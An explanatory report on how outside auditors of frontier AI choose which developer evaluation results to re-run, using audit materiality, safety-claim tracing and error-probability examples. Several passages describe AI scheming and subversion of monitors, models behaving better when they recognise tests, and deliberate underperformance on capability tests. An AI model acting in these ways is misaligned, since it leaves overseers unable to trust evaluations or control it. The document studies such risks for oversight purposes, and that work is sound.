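# Choosing which AI evaluation results to re-run independently

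## What does a checker re-run, and why only some of it?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. For example, they assess how much a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and whether it could do AI research without supervision. Researchers call these tests evaluations. The developer usually designs, runs and scores them, then reports the scores in a system card, the document it publishes alongside a new model.

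The scores matter because developers base decisions on them. Leading developers have each written a safety framework, a policy that links what a model can do to the protections it needs. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI companies, describes the usual procedure as having two stages. First, the developer's own staff test whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. If it has, the developer adds those safeguards, tests whether they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to proceed. A model's safeguard level is the set of security and misuse protections it ends up with.

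In an invented example, a developer's framework sets a biology threshold, which a model reaches once it can guide a person with undergraduate training through producing a known pathogen. The developer must then apply stricter safeguards, such as tighter filters on biology questions and better protection against theft of the model. To test a new model against this threshold, the developer gives it 200 questions that each ask it to find the fault in a failed laboratory procedure, having decided beforehand that 60% correct will count as reaching the threshold. The model gets 54%, so the developer keeps its ordinary safeguards, releases the model, and reports the score in the system card along with 39 others.

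That 54% is a reported result, meaning one score for one version of the model in one test set-up. The set-up includes the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts the model gets at each question and any tools it can use. These affect how much of its ability the model shows. Researchers call the effort to bring out that ability elicitation. With more elicitation, the same model might have reached 63%, and the developer would have had to apply the stricter safeguards. Real frameworks seldom depend this much on a single score, since developers tend to weigh several tests together with expert opinion. But outsiders see mainly the reported scores, and if an important one is wrong, the safeguards may be wrong too.

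### Re-runs, reviews and new tests

Suppose an outside body, the checker, wants to know whether the 54% is right. The checker might be an auditing firm, an evaluation organisation or a government institute. It can check the figure in several ways, and people often call all of them "third-party testing".

In a re-run, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "replication testing", the checker repeats the developer's own test with the same 200 questions, prompts, scoring rules and model version. If the checker also gets 55%, the reported result holds. If it gets 64%, something went wrong in one of the two runs, and the checker and the developer have to work out what. According to the Forum, outsiders who follow the written procedure may find that the developer made a mistake in implementing it. Other possible causes it lists are a score that jumps when a prompt is reworded slightly, a scoring method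 with a bias nobody had noticed, and a setting such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers.

In a review of methods, the checker runs no tests but reads the questions, the scoring rules and the statistical analysis to judge whether the test measures what the developer thinks it measures. For example, a test about pathogens may show only that the model knows general microbiology, and a hacking exercise may reward skill at puzzles more than skill at real attacks. A re-run wouldn't reveal either flaw, because repeating a badly chosen test gives the same misleading 54%. It would also repeat any weakness in the developer's elicitation. However, the Forum points out that reviewers can't catch implementation errors, or faults that appear only while the test is running. The Forum also describes a broader kind of review, in which assessors look for weak steps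 in the developer's whole argument, from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe enough.

A checker can also design new tests. Outside biologists might write a hundred new questions, or watch novices attempt the procedure in a laboratory with the model's help. If the model did very well, that would cast doubt on the developer's conclusion about biology, but it would not show that the 54% was wrong, since the two tests measure somewhat different things. The Forum treats such work as a separate function of outside assessment, which is to check whether a safety claim still holds when tested with a different method.

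Developers may invite outside assessors without asking them to re-run anything. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sorts the company's work with outside assessors into three forms, none of which is a re-run in the strict sense. In "independent evaluations", outside teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, they tested, among other things, the model's ability to work autonomously over long periods, its tendency to deceive, and its skill at planning laboratory work and cyberattacks. In "subject-matter expert probing", specialists try out their own scenarios and rate how much the model would help a novice. The third form is a review of methods, and OpenAI's main example is the review of a test that outsiders might well have wanted to repeat.

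The example is gpt-oss, OpenAI's release of open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, and train the model further. Testing only the version OpenAI planned to release would therefore have missed what a malicious user could turn it into. So OpenAI trained the models towards harmful ability, a technique called adversarial fine-tuning. It then measured their capabilities to see whether an attacker could bring them up to "High" in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, as OpenAI's safety framework defines that level.

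OpenAI asked the outside assessors to review this work and make recommendations, not to repeat it. Over several weeks, it showed them records of the models' test runs and details of the fine-tuning, and collected their proposals in a structured form. Some proposals changed the final fine-tuning procedure, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it rejected the others. OpenAI says it chose a review because worst-case experiments on this scale need infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI labs have, so an independent attempt would probably have revealed little about the worst case.

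The argument is a fair one. An outside team with a fraction of OpenAI's computing power would probably have produced a weaker attack and a falsely comforting score. Still, this is the company's own account of why nobody repeated its test, and the review left open exactly what a review always leaves open. Assessors who read the records of a training run can criticise its design, but they can't tell from the records whether a second run would have ended in the same place. The test they did not repeat was also the one that addressed the core safety question about the release, and a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. A checker who chooses re-runs by price alone may end up skipping results like this one. (Once the weights were public, any well-equipped laboratory could attempt the experiment for itself, but by then the decision to release had been taken out of everyone's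 hands.)

### Why checkers repeat only part of the list

The most obvious obstacle to re-running a test is the time and money it takes, which vary enormously between tests. In the invented system card, a checker could repeat the 200 biology questions in an afternoon once it had access to the model. If another of the 40 results came from a trial in which novices spent weeks in a laboratory, the checker would have to recruit new novices and wait weeks more. Developers want to release their models, and a finding that arrives after the release can't affect it.

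Some results are hard to repeat whatever the budget. The checker needs the same version of the model, or one very close to it, and full documentation of the original procedure, from the exact prompts to the scoring rubric. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that both are often hard to get. Some test methods reveal dangerous information, and others rely on trade secrets or on computer systems that the developer can't safely share. Models can also answer the same question differently each time, so two runs of the same test may differ by a few points even when both are done correctly.

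The tester's identity can also affect the result. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same, varied only the identity they presented to the model, and reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The tester's apparent identity is therefore part of the set-up of a re-run, just as the prompts are. If the developer's staff ran the original test under their own names and the checker re-runs it without those names, the scores may differ for reasons other than error.

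Qualified people are also scarce. The Forum says few outside organisations can do this kind of work rigorously and securely, and a checker needs a biologist for the biology tests and a security specialist for the cyber tests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than an auditor with none, because neither can get anything done. His remedy is to give auditors access to the company's staff. The remark also applies to test results, because access to everything does not help a checker much until the checker knows where to start.

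According to the Frontier Model Forum's account of replication testing, assessors might re-run an entire set of evaluations, with identical prompts and scoring, when the risks are high and they have the resources. More often, they concentrate on results that worry them because they are "surprising, safety-critical, or hover near decision thresholds". The Forum gives the example of a developer who reports that a model falls narrowly below the threshold for autonomous AI research. Repeating the tests behind that result would help confirm the claim.

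A surprising result, or anomalous score, differs from what a checker would expect from other evidence about the model. A result is safety-critical if a plausible error in it would mean that the developer had to change the safeguard level or reconsider the release. Financial auditors use a similar test, which they call materiality. A result near a threshold is most worrying when it lies just below, because a small error in the developer's favour is then enough to let the developer avoid the stronger safeguards.

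A single result can meet several of these grounds. The 54% in the invented case is six points below the threshold, and it also determines which safeguards the model gets. If the developer's previous, weaker model had scored 58% on the same questions, the 54% would be surprising as well. A checker who could do only six re-runs out of 40 would surely include this one.

Suppose the same system card gives a score of 12% on a hacking test. The threshold is far away, the previous model scored 11%, and nobody's decision seems to depend on the number. None of the Forum's three grounds would lead a checker to re-run it. Yet the 12% might be too low because a fault in the scoring program marks correct answers as wrong, and the same fault might have lowered the previous model's score too. A checker would find the fault only by re-running some results it had no reason to suspect. This is the reason for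 a fourth ground, chance. The checker picks some of its re-runs at random, so that any result on the list can be chosen.

In its account of replication testing, the Forum does not mention chance, rank its three grounds, or say how many results a checker should repeat. It presents the report as a description of what its member firms do or have considered, and says that prescribed standards do not yet exist. A checker would be re-running these same firms' results, which is a reason to treat the three grounds as a sensible starting point and not as a settled method.

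### How much an audit takes on trust

When a checker doesn't re-run a result, it accepts that result on the developer's word or on indirect evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-step scale, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much an audit relies on such trust. It defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, along with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, by an auditor with deep and secure access to non-public information.

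At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels they assume less and examine the company as a whole, including how it uses its models internally, guards them and makes decisions about safety. AAL-1 corresponds to the best of present practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI generally. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risk across the company more broadly. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally infeasible for now. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out "materially significant deception" by the company, a much stronger finding than any outside assessor can offer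 today.

Re-runs are directly relevant to the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2. An auditor that wants to rely less on a developer's statement that a model scored 54% can study the developer's records, which also come from the developer, or re-run the evaluation to get its own score. If the auditor re-runs six of 40 results and all six hold, it has good evidence about those six, but it can draw conclusions about the other 34 only by assuming that they resemble the six. Whether that assumption is safe depends on how the auditor picked the six. If it picked the six cheapest to re-run, for example, it would learn little about the expensive ones.

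Findings can also go out of date because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to be published with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions no longer apply. A successful re-run of the 54% therefore supports the score for one version of the model. If the developer later updates the model, the checker has to decide whether the old result still belongs on the list or whether the new version needs its own test first.

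### The position in December 2026

Deciding what to re-run has become more pressing because several large developers are about to have external auditors. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises its four layers. Companies should set up internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, both during training and after release. An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an independent external auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes the problems.

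The accord originally had no dates. In early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form its internal safety team and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and the companies aim to hold a first board committee meeting. The order is a little odd, since an auditor could start work a month before the company has set the standards for the controls being audited. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

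In an essay on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. Krywko reports that at Anthropic they would have access comparable to the company's own risk teams and the right to publish what they find, although Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material. They could get the right model version and the original prompts far more easily than an outside firm can. Critics Krywko interviewed fear that these evaluators would also grow too close to the companies, one of several problems of access and independence that affect any checker.

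State law is moving in the same direction. An Illinois act will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

Published accounts of the accord give little guidance on how an auditor should choose which results to re-run. In Mascellino's summary, the external auditor must judge whether the controls work, but there is no rule for choosing among results. Because the controls include monitoring capabilities, the auditor could re-run evaluations, but could also rely on documents and interviews. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a line from the accord that leaves room to "codify these steps into laws and regulations" later. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers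 reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the provisions on outside evaluation as broad and notes that the government announced no means of enforcing them.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord leaves open who may do an assessment, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and stands to gain from stricter rules, but her example is hard to dismiss. An evaluator accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, and customers take it for an endorsement of the whole system. A checker who re-ran six easy results and published only the word "confirmed" would mislead readers in the same way. Desai wants assessors to state what they examined and what they left out.

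Brundage and colleagues would standardise the audit process but leave much of the choice to the auditor, who should be free to set criteria and change the scope of the work as problems emerge. Krywko found in September, however, that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit involves. The auditors whom the six companies hire this month can use the Frontier Model Forum's three grounds, but will otherwise have to decide for themselves what to re-run or negotiate it with the companies that pay them.

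## Which reported results decide how a model is safeguarded?

Financial auditors face much the same problem as a checker who has 40 test results and can re-run only six. A large company records millions of transactions a year, and its auditor can examine only a small share of them. Auditors therefore start by asking how big an error would have to be to change what a reader of the accounts decides. They call an error that large "material", and they concentrate on the parts of the accounts where there could be one.

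### How auditors decide which errors matter

ISA 320, the international auditing standard on materiality, requires the auditor to set a materiality figure for the accounts as a whole when planning the audit. Auditors usually take a percentage of a benchmark, and the standard mentions 5% of pre-tax profit as a possible choice for a manufacturer. With that choice, a manufacturer that earns $100 million before tax has an overall materiality of $5 million.

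An auditor who looked only for errors of $5 million or more could miss two $3 million errors that together overstate profit by $6 million. So ISA 320 also requires a lower figure, performance materiality, which the auditor uses to decide how much to test. Audit firms commonly set it at half to three quarters of the overall figure. At half, it would be $2.5 million here, and the auditor would plan tests that could catch either error. The gap between the two figures also leaves some room for errors the auditor never finds.

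The rules for auditing listed companies in the United States work in the same way but use an older name. The PCAOB, which oversees those audits, calls the working figure "tolerable misstatement" in *Auditing Standard 11*, now numbered AS 2105. INCP's *Clarified auditing standards*, a guide to another American standard, AU-C 320, explains that the newer text replaced this term with "performance materiality". The PCAOB standard also requires auditors to set separate levels for particular accounts where a smaller error would influence investors. Its example is dealings between a company and people connected to it, where a conflict of interest can make a small misstatement important.

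The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, addressed small errors in Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, issued in August 1999. Some companies and auditors had been treating any error below 5% as immaterial. The bulletin accepts the 5% threshold as a first step but not as the whole test. A smaller error may be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend, raises managers' pay or makes the company appear to comply with a loan agreement.

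Suppose the manufacturer's bank can demand early repayment of its loan if annual profit falls below $100 million. The company reports $100.5 million, but the true figure is $99.5 million. The $1 million error is far below the $5 million and below even the $2.5 million, yet with the correct figure, the bank could have demanded repayment.

A capability threshold works like the condition in that loan. An error of six points would be unremarkable in most tests, but in the invented biology test it would change the safeguard level, so the 54% is a deciding result. An error is more likely to move a score across a threshold when the score is close to it, but even a close score is material only if the threshold matters for a decision.

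Evaluation results also inform decisions other than safeguards and release. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the company uses safety evaluations to choose the focus of its next round of safety training. Anthropic adds that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations somebody built. Customers and governments may rely on that claim even if no safeguard depends on it, so a result behind a public safety claim can be material too. Evaluation results may also come to inform decisions about whether to continue training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI says it is still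 working towards full safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough.

Performance materiality is harder to apply to test scores, which don't add up to a total as dollars do. But the scores can all be wrong in the same direction. If the developer gave its model too little time in every test, the biology score might be four points too low, and so might several others the developer considered with it. No single error would change the decision, but together they might. A checker could therefore look into any gap of four points or more between its own score and the developer's, rather than only gaps of six or more, as long as four points is more than it would expect between two correct runs.

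### From the claim back to the test

To find the deciding results, a checker can start with the developer's conclusion and work backwards. Suppose the developer writes in its system card that the model gives novices no significant help in making pathogens. The safety framework shows which threshold this claim relates to and what the developer must do if the model reaches it. The system card should then show the developer's evidence for placing the model below the threshold, such as the 54% result and the opinions of five biologists who had tried the model.

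The checker now supposes that the 54% should have been 63% and asks what the developer would have done. If a score of 60% is enough on its own to require more safeguards under the developer's rules, the developer would have had to add them. If the five biologists could have overruled the score, the 54% matters less, and the checker may learn more by asking how the developer chose the biologists and what it asked them. The checker asks the same question about every result on the list, and will probably find that for most of the 40, nothing would have changed.

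Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 30, 2026) applies this approach to a whole assessment. It proposes that evaluators placed inside a company should try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. Apollo is an evaluation organisation that would do this work. The danger the paper addresses is scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they didn't intend.

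A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) named four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence. All of them concern subversion, which here means a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
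- The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
- If the model reasoned its way towards subversion, someone would detect it.

Apollo's developer needs all four claims to hold, so strong evidence for one can't make up for the failure of another. Only the second rests mainly on evaluation scores. The evidence for the first is in training data and records, and the evidence for the third is in logs of how the company used the model. A checker who re-ran every evaluation in the system card and confirmed all the results would still have left much of this argument unchecked.

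The third claim also depends on the fourth. Six months without an alarm is reassuring only if the developer's monitors would have detected an attempt. Suppose the developer tested its monitor on 100 planted examples of subversive reasoning and reported that it caught 95. If a re-run caught only 60, the lack of alarms would be much weaker evidence. The 95% figure might appear in the middle of a long system card, far from any capability threshold, so a checker who looked only at thresholds would miss it even though two of the four claims depend on it.

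Even a correct score supports a claim only under certain assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should require developers to name and justify these assumptions. Examples include that the developer has thought of all the serious ways a model could cause harm, that a test task is a good stand-in for the real one, and that elicitation brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think that many such assumptions can't currently be justified well, and that development should stop if a developer fails to justify them. A checker who disagrees about stopping development can still use the list to decide where reviewing the methods would be a better use of time than re-running the evaluation.

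### One result or three

How much a re-run is worth also depends on what other evidence there is. In another invented case, a developer says that its model can't break into a well-defended company network without human help. Such an attack takes three abilities: finding a weakness in the network, writing code that exploits it, and moving from computer to computer without setting off an alarm. The developer bases its claim on a test of only the second ability, which the model failed.

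That single result carries the conclusion. Suppose the checker puts the chance that it is wrong, and that the model can write the code after all, at 10%. Then there is a 10% chance that the developer has no good evidence for its claim. (The claim could still be true, since the model might lack one of the other two abilities, but nobody has tested them.)

Now suppose the developer tests all three abilities and the model fails every time. The attack needs all three, so the model could carry it out only if all three results are wrong. If each result has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Confirming the result in the first case removes a 10% risk, while confirming one of these three removes a 0.1% risk. If the two checks require the same resources, the checker should start with the first case.

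This calculation relies heavily on the tests being independent, and AI tests often aren't. Developers tend to run many tests through the same software, called a harness, which gives the model its tools and instructions and lets it act over many steps. OpenAI notes in its guidance on trustworthy third-party evaluations that the harness can change how a model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. If the harness in the cyber case cuts the model off too early, the model may fail all three tests for the same reason.

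Suppose there is a 5% chance of such a fault, and that it would make all three results wrong. If each result's total chance of error is still 10%, its chance of being wrong for reasons of its own must be about 5.3%, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is roughly 0.10. The chance that all three are wrong is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or just over 5%. The conclusion is about fifty times as likely to lose its support as before, even though each test is just as reliable.

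Suppose instead that each of the three tests covers a separate way of attacking the network, and that any one of the three would be enough for a successful attack. The developer can then call the model safe only if all three results are right, so each is a deciding result. If each result independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

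| Evidence for "the model can't do it" | Chance that each result is wrong | Chance that the evidence fails |
|---|---|---|
| One test of one necessary ability | 10% | 10% |
| Three necessary abilities, independent errors | 10% | 0.1% |
| Three necessary abilities, one shared harness | 10% | about 5% |
| Three separate ways to cause the harm, independent errors | 10% | about 27% |

The percentages are invented, and a real checker could only guess at them, but the order of the rows matters more. A system card that lists three failed tests could belong in any of the last three rows, so the checker has to find out which.

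When the three tests share a harness, the checker can get most of the benefit of repeating them all by re-running just one, provided it builds its own harness from the written procedure. If the model fails again, the checker has good evidence that the common fault is absent, and one sound failure is enough to rule out the attack. Borrowing the developer's harness would probably reproduce the fault along with the score.

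Actual safety arguments can be much more complicated. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the part on misalignment consists of eight numbered claims, several of them with sub-claims. The third claim is that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour unnoticed is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it. Anthropic rates the misalignment as "unlikely" based on two of them, which draw on experience with earlier Anthropic models and on an assessment of the alignment of the models the report covers. It rates the misalignment as only "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two, which draw on experience with training processes designed to be adversarial and on the training that the covered models received.

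The conclusion is therefore stronger than any one of its four supports. This is reasonable if the supports can fail separately, as in the second row of the table, but much less so if one cause could undermine several at once. Anthropic lists a possible cause of this kind among the report's limitations, which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If models behave better when they recognise a test, this could distort the assessment of the present models, and also the experience with earlier ones to the extent that it came from tests. A result that measures how often models recognise tests may so deserve a re-run before many of the alignment scores.

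*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches three arguments a developer might make: that its model is incapable of scheming, that it is incapable of doing serious harm by scheming, and that the developer's controls would prevent the harm even if the model tried. The first two both rely on the model doing badly in capability tests, so a model that deliberately underperformed would invalidate both. The third can still hold if the developer tests its controls against an attacker who is really trying.

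### What carried recent decisions

In practice, a single score seldom decides how a model is safeguarded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, covers two biological and chemical thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Claude Fable 5.

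A checker now has little reason to re-run the CB-1 tests, because Anthropic already treats the model as having that ability and a higher score would not change its safeguards. An error in the CB-2 evidence could mean that the safeguards are too weak, so re-runs should begin there. However, in the card's summary, Anthropic presents the CB-2 finding as an overall judgment and names no single score as the basis for it. The checker would have to go through the individual biology results and work out which ones, if wrong, would have changed that judgment.

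Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic kept this arrangement for their successors, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9. Capability scores can't explain why the safeguards differ, since the two versions have the same underlying abilities. The safeguards differ because of who the users are, so for Mythos the checker would need to look at how well the vetting works.

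In cybersecurity, Anthropic's decision was based in large part on precaution. Because Fable 5.1 was more capable than earlier models, Anthropic chose what it called a wider safety margin and accepted that its filters would block some harmless requests. It also reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way around the safeguards). The jailbreak finding is the one to check first, because a critical jailbreak would mean that the safeguards don't work. A hacking score five points higher would only give Anthropic another reason for a margin it had already adopted.

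Anthropic assessed the risk from automated AI research as low because the model remained much less capable than the company's own researchers and was speeding up their work in line with existing trends. It added that outside tests by the evaluation organisation METR were consistent with this view. The earlier card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, openly based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had become too capable for most of the automated tests in this area. None of the employees thought that the model could be made into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. A checker can't re-run their opinions like a benchmark, but it could ask a larger group of staff the same question anonymously and see whether they give the same answer.

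Sometimes the deciding result is in another document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, bases its alignment risk assessment on a comparison with Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. The argument is that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying alignment properties. If the assessment of Fable 5 was too favourable, the one for Opus 5 probably is too, and re-running only the tests in the Opus 5 card might not reveal it. By September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, no longer very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so again no score had crossed a threshold.

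Outsiders dispute some of these judgments. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long review of Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) put one of the card's findings on autonomy under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here". A re-run might not settle such a dispute, because people can accept every score and still disagree about what the scores imply together.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives scores a formal but limited role. A score above an automated test's indicator level suggests that the model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the evidence and advises the company's leadership. OpenAI has also applied stronger safeguards before the evidence required them. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help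 a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it made a similar precautionary choice about GPT-5.3-Codex and cybersecurity.

Once a developer has added safeguards in response to a model's biology scores, repeating the biology tests is less useful than re-running the tests that show whether the safeguards work. Any results that place the model below the next threshold also become more important to repeat.

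Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets an alert threshold below each of its "critical capability levels". In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one of the cyber levels but not the level itself. The company responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. A score that was wrongly below the alert threshold would not have immediately weakened any safeguard, but it could have delayed the tests that would have shown the need for one. A checker should therefore also count scores compared with the alert threshold among the results that decide how a model is safeguarded.

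### When the developer's account is wrong

The main weakness of this tracing is that it depends on the developer's explanation of its own reasoning. Staff usually write a system card when the decision is already made or nearly made. They may present a result as decisive because it looks good in print, when the people who approved the release based their decision on something else. They may describe three tests as independent without mentioning that all three used the same harness, or leave out a fourth test that the model passed. A checker who followed such an account would re-run the wrong results, confirm every one of them, and make the account more convincing.

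The checker can compare the published account with records from the time of the decision. These might include the memo to the people who approved the release, the minutes of their meeting, earlier drafts of the system card, and the plan that set the 60% mark. If the developer finalized the plan after the first test run, it may have chosen the mark already knowing the score. The harness logs can also show how many times the developer ran a test and whether it reported every run. The developer produced these records too, but keeping a dozen of them consistent with a false account would be much harder than writing one false paragraph for publication.

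The framework needs the same care, because a change in a threshold can make a result material or immaterial even if the score stays the same. Anthropic put three versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026, and publishes each with a marked-up comparison to the one before. Its August *Risk Report* has separate sections on updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A checker should use the version in force on the day of the decision, and should ask why a threshold changed if a model was close to the old one.

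Staff can often explain what the documents leave out. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to let evaluators speak candidly and one-to-one with relevant employees. It also asks that evaluators have the same access to systems and data as the senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, also recommends access equivalent to that of the developer's own risk assessors.

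In practice, evaluators get less than that. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside the company for four months on the same four areas as Apollo's claims. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results, records of training interventions, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The list doesn't include the memos or minutes behind a release decision.

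Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but considers it well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The rule on employee statements constrains re-runs less than other work. If an engineer mentions that a cyber score looked too low, the checker can re-run that test and publish its own score without relying on the engineer's statement as evidence.

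A checker without inside access can still use a developer's past decisions to see which scores have mattered to it. If a score rose by ten points over three models and the safeguards never changed, the score probably didn't affect the safeguards within that range, even if the system card says it did. The checker can also ask for the developer's argument in advance. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state what claim a test's set-up was designed to support. If a developer writes this down before it sees the score, along with the result that would change its mind, it will find it much harder to change its reasoning later.

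If a developer offers no records, interviews or advance statement, the checker can refuse to count its tests as backing each other up. It would then treat each of three supposedly independent tests as if the conclusion depended on it alone, and list all three as deciding results. This uses more of the budget, and some of the re-runs will prove unnecessary, but the developer can shorten the list by supplying the records.

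## Should results just below a threshold come first?

After tracing a developer's conclusions back to the tests behind them, a checker may still have more decisive results than it can re-run. One way to order them is by distance from the threshold, starting with the scores just below it. A small error is enough to put such a score on the wrong side, and the developer benefits from a score below the threshold.

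### How likely an error is to change the conclusion

Suppose a developer sets the threshold at 50% and its model solves 46 of 100 hacking tasks. The model might score differently on another 100 tasks, or on a second attempt at the same ones, so 46% is only an estimate of its true rate, the share it would solve over a very large number of such tasks.

The standard error measures how far an estimate like this typically strays from the true rate by luck. For a score p on n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.46 × 0.54/100), or about 5 points. The score is 4 points, or 0.8 standard errors, below the threshold. If the checker starts with no opinion about the true rate (a flat prior) and assumes that luck follows a bell curve, the chance that the true rate is 50% or higher is about 21%. For a score of 30%, which is more than four standard errors below the threshold, that chance would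 be less than 1 in 100,000.

The 30% result may also be worth re-running, because a test can be faulty as well as unlucky. Suppose each of the two results has a 5% chance that a fault, such as a time limit that cuts the model off too early, has halved the score. Without the fault, the 46% would have been about 92% and the 30% about 60%, so both conclusions would be wrong. The chance of a wrong conclusion is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.21, or about 25%, for the 46% result. For the 30% result it is a little under 5%, because even if a fault halved the score, the true rate could still be below 50% and the score a lucky one.

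| Chance that a fault halved the score | Chance that 46% is on the wrong side | Chance that 30% is on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | almost 0% |
| 1% | 22% | 1% |
| 5% | 25% | 4% |
| 30% | 45% | 26% |

Within each row, the conclusion from the score nearer the threshold is more likely to be wrong. But two tests in the same system card may belong in different rows. If the 46% score comes from a simple quiz with a 1% chance of a serious fault, its conclusion has a 22% chance of being wrong. If the 30% score comes from a simulated company network with dozens of machines, any of which might fail to start, the chance of a fault could easily be 30%, which gives its conclusion a 26% chance of being wrong. In that case, the checker should start with the 30% score, even though it is further from the threshold.

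The size of a fault also matters. A fault that lowers the model's score by five points would change the conclusion from the 46% result but not from the 30% result. The possibility of small faults is therefore a reason to check results near the threshold, but a large fault could change the conclusion from almost any result below it.

### What a second run can settle

These percentages include every way the conclusion could be wrong, and a re-run can't detect all of them. Most of the 25% for the score near the threshold comes from luck. Whether a re-run reduces that part depends on the kind of luck.

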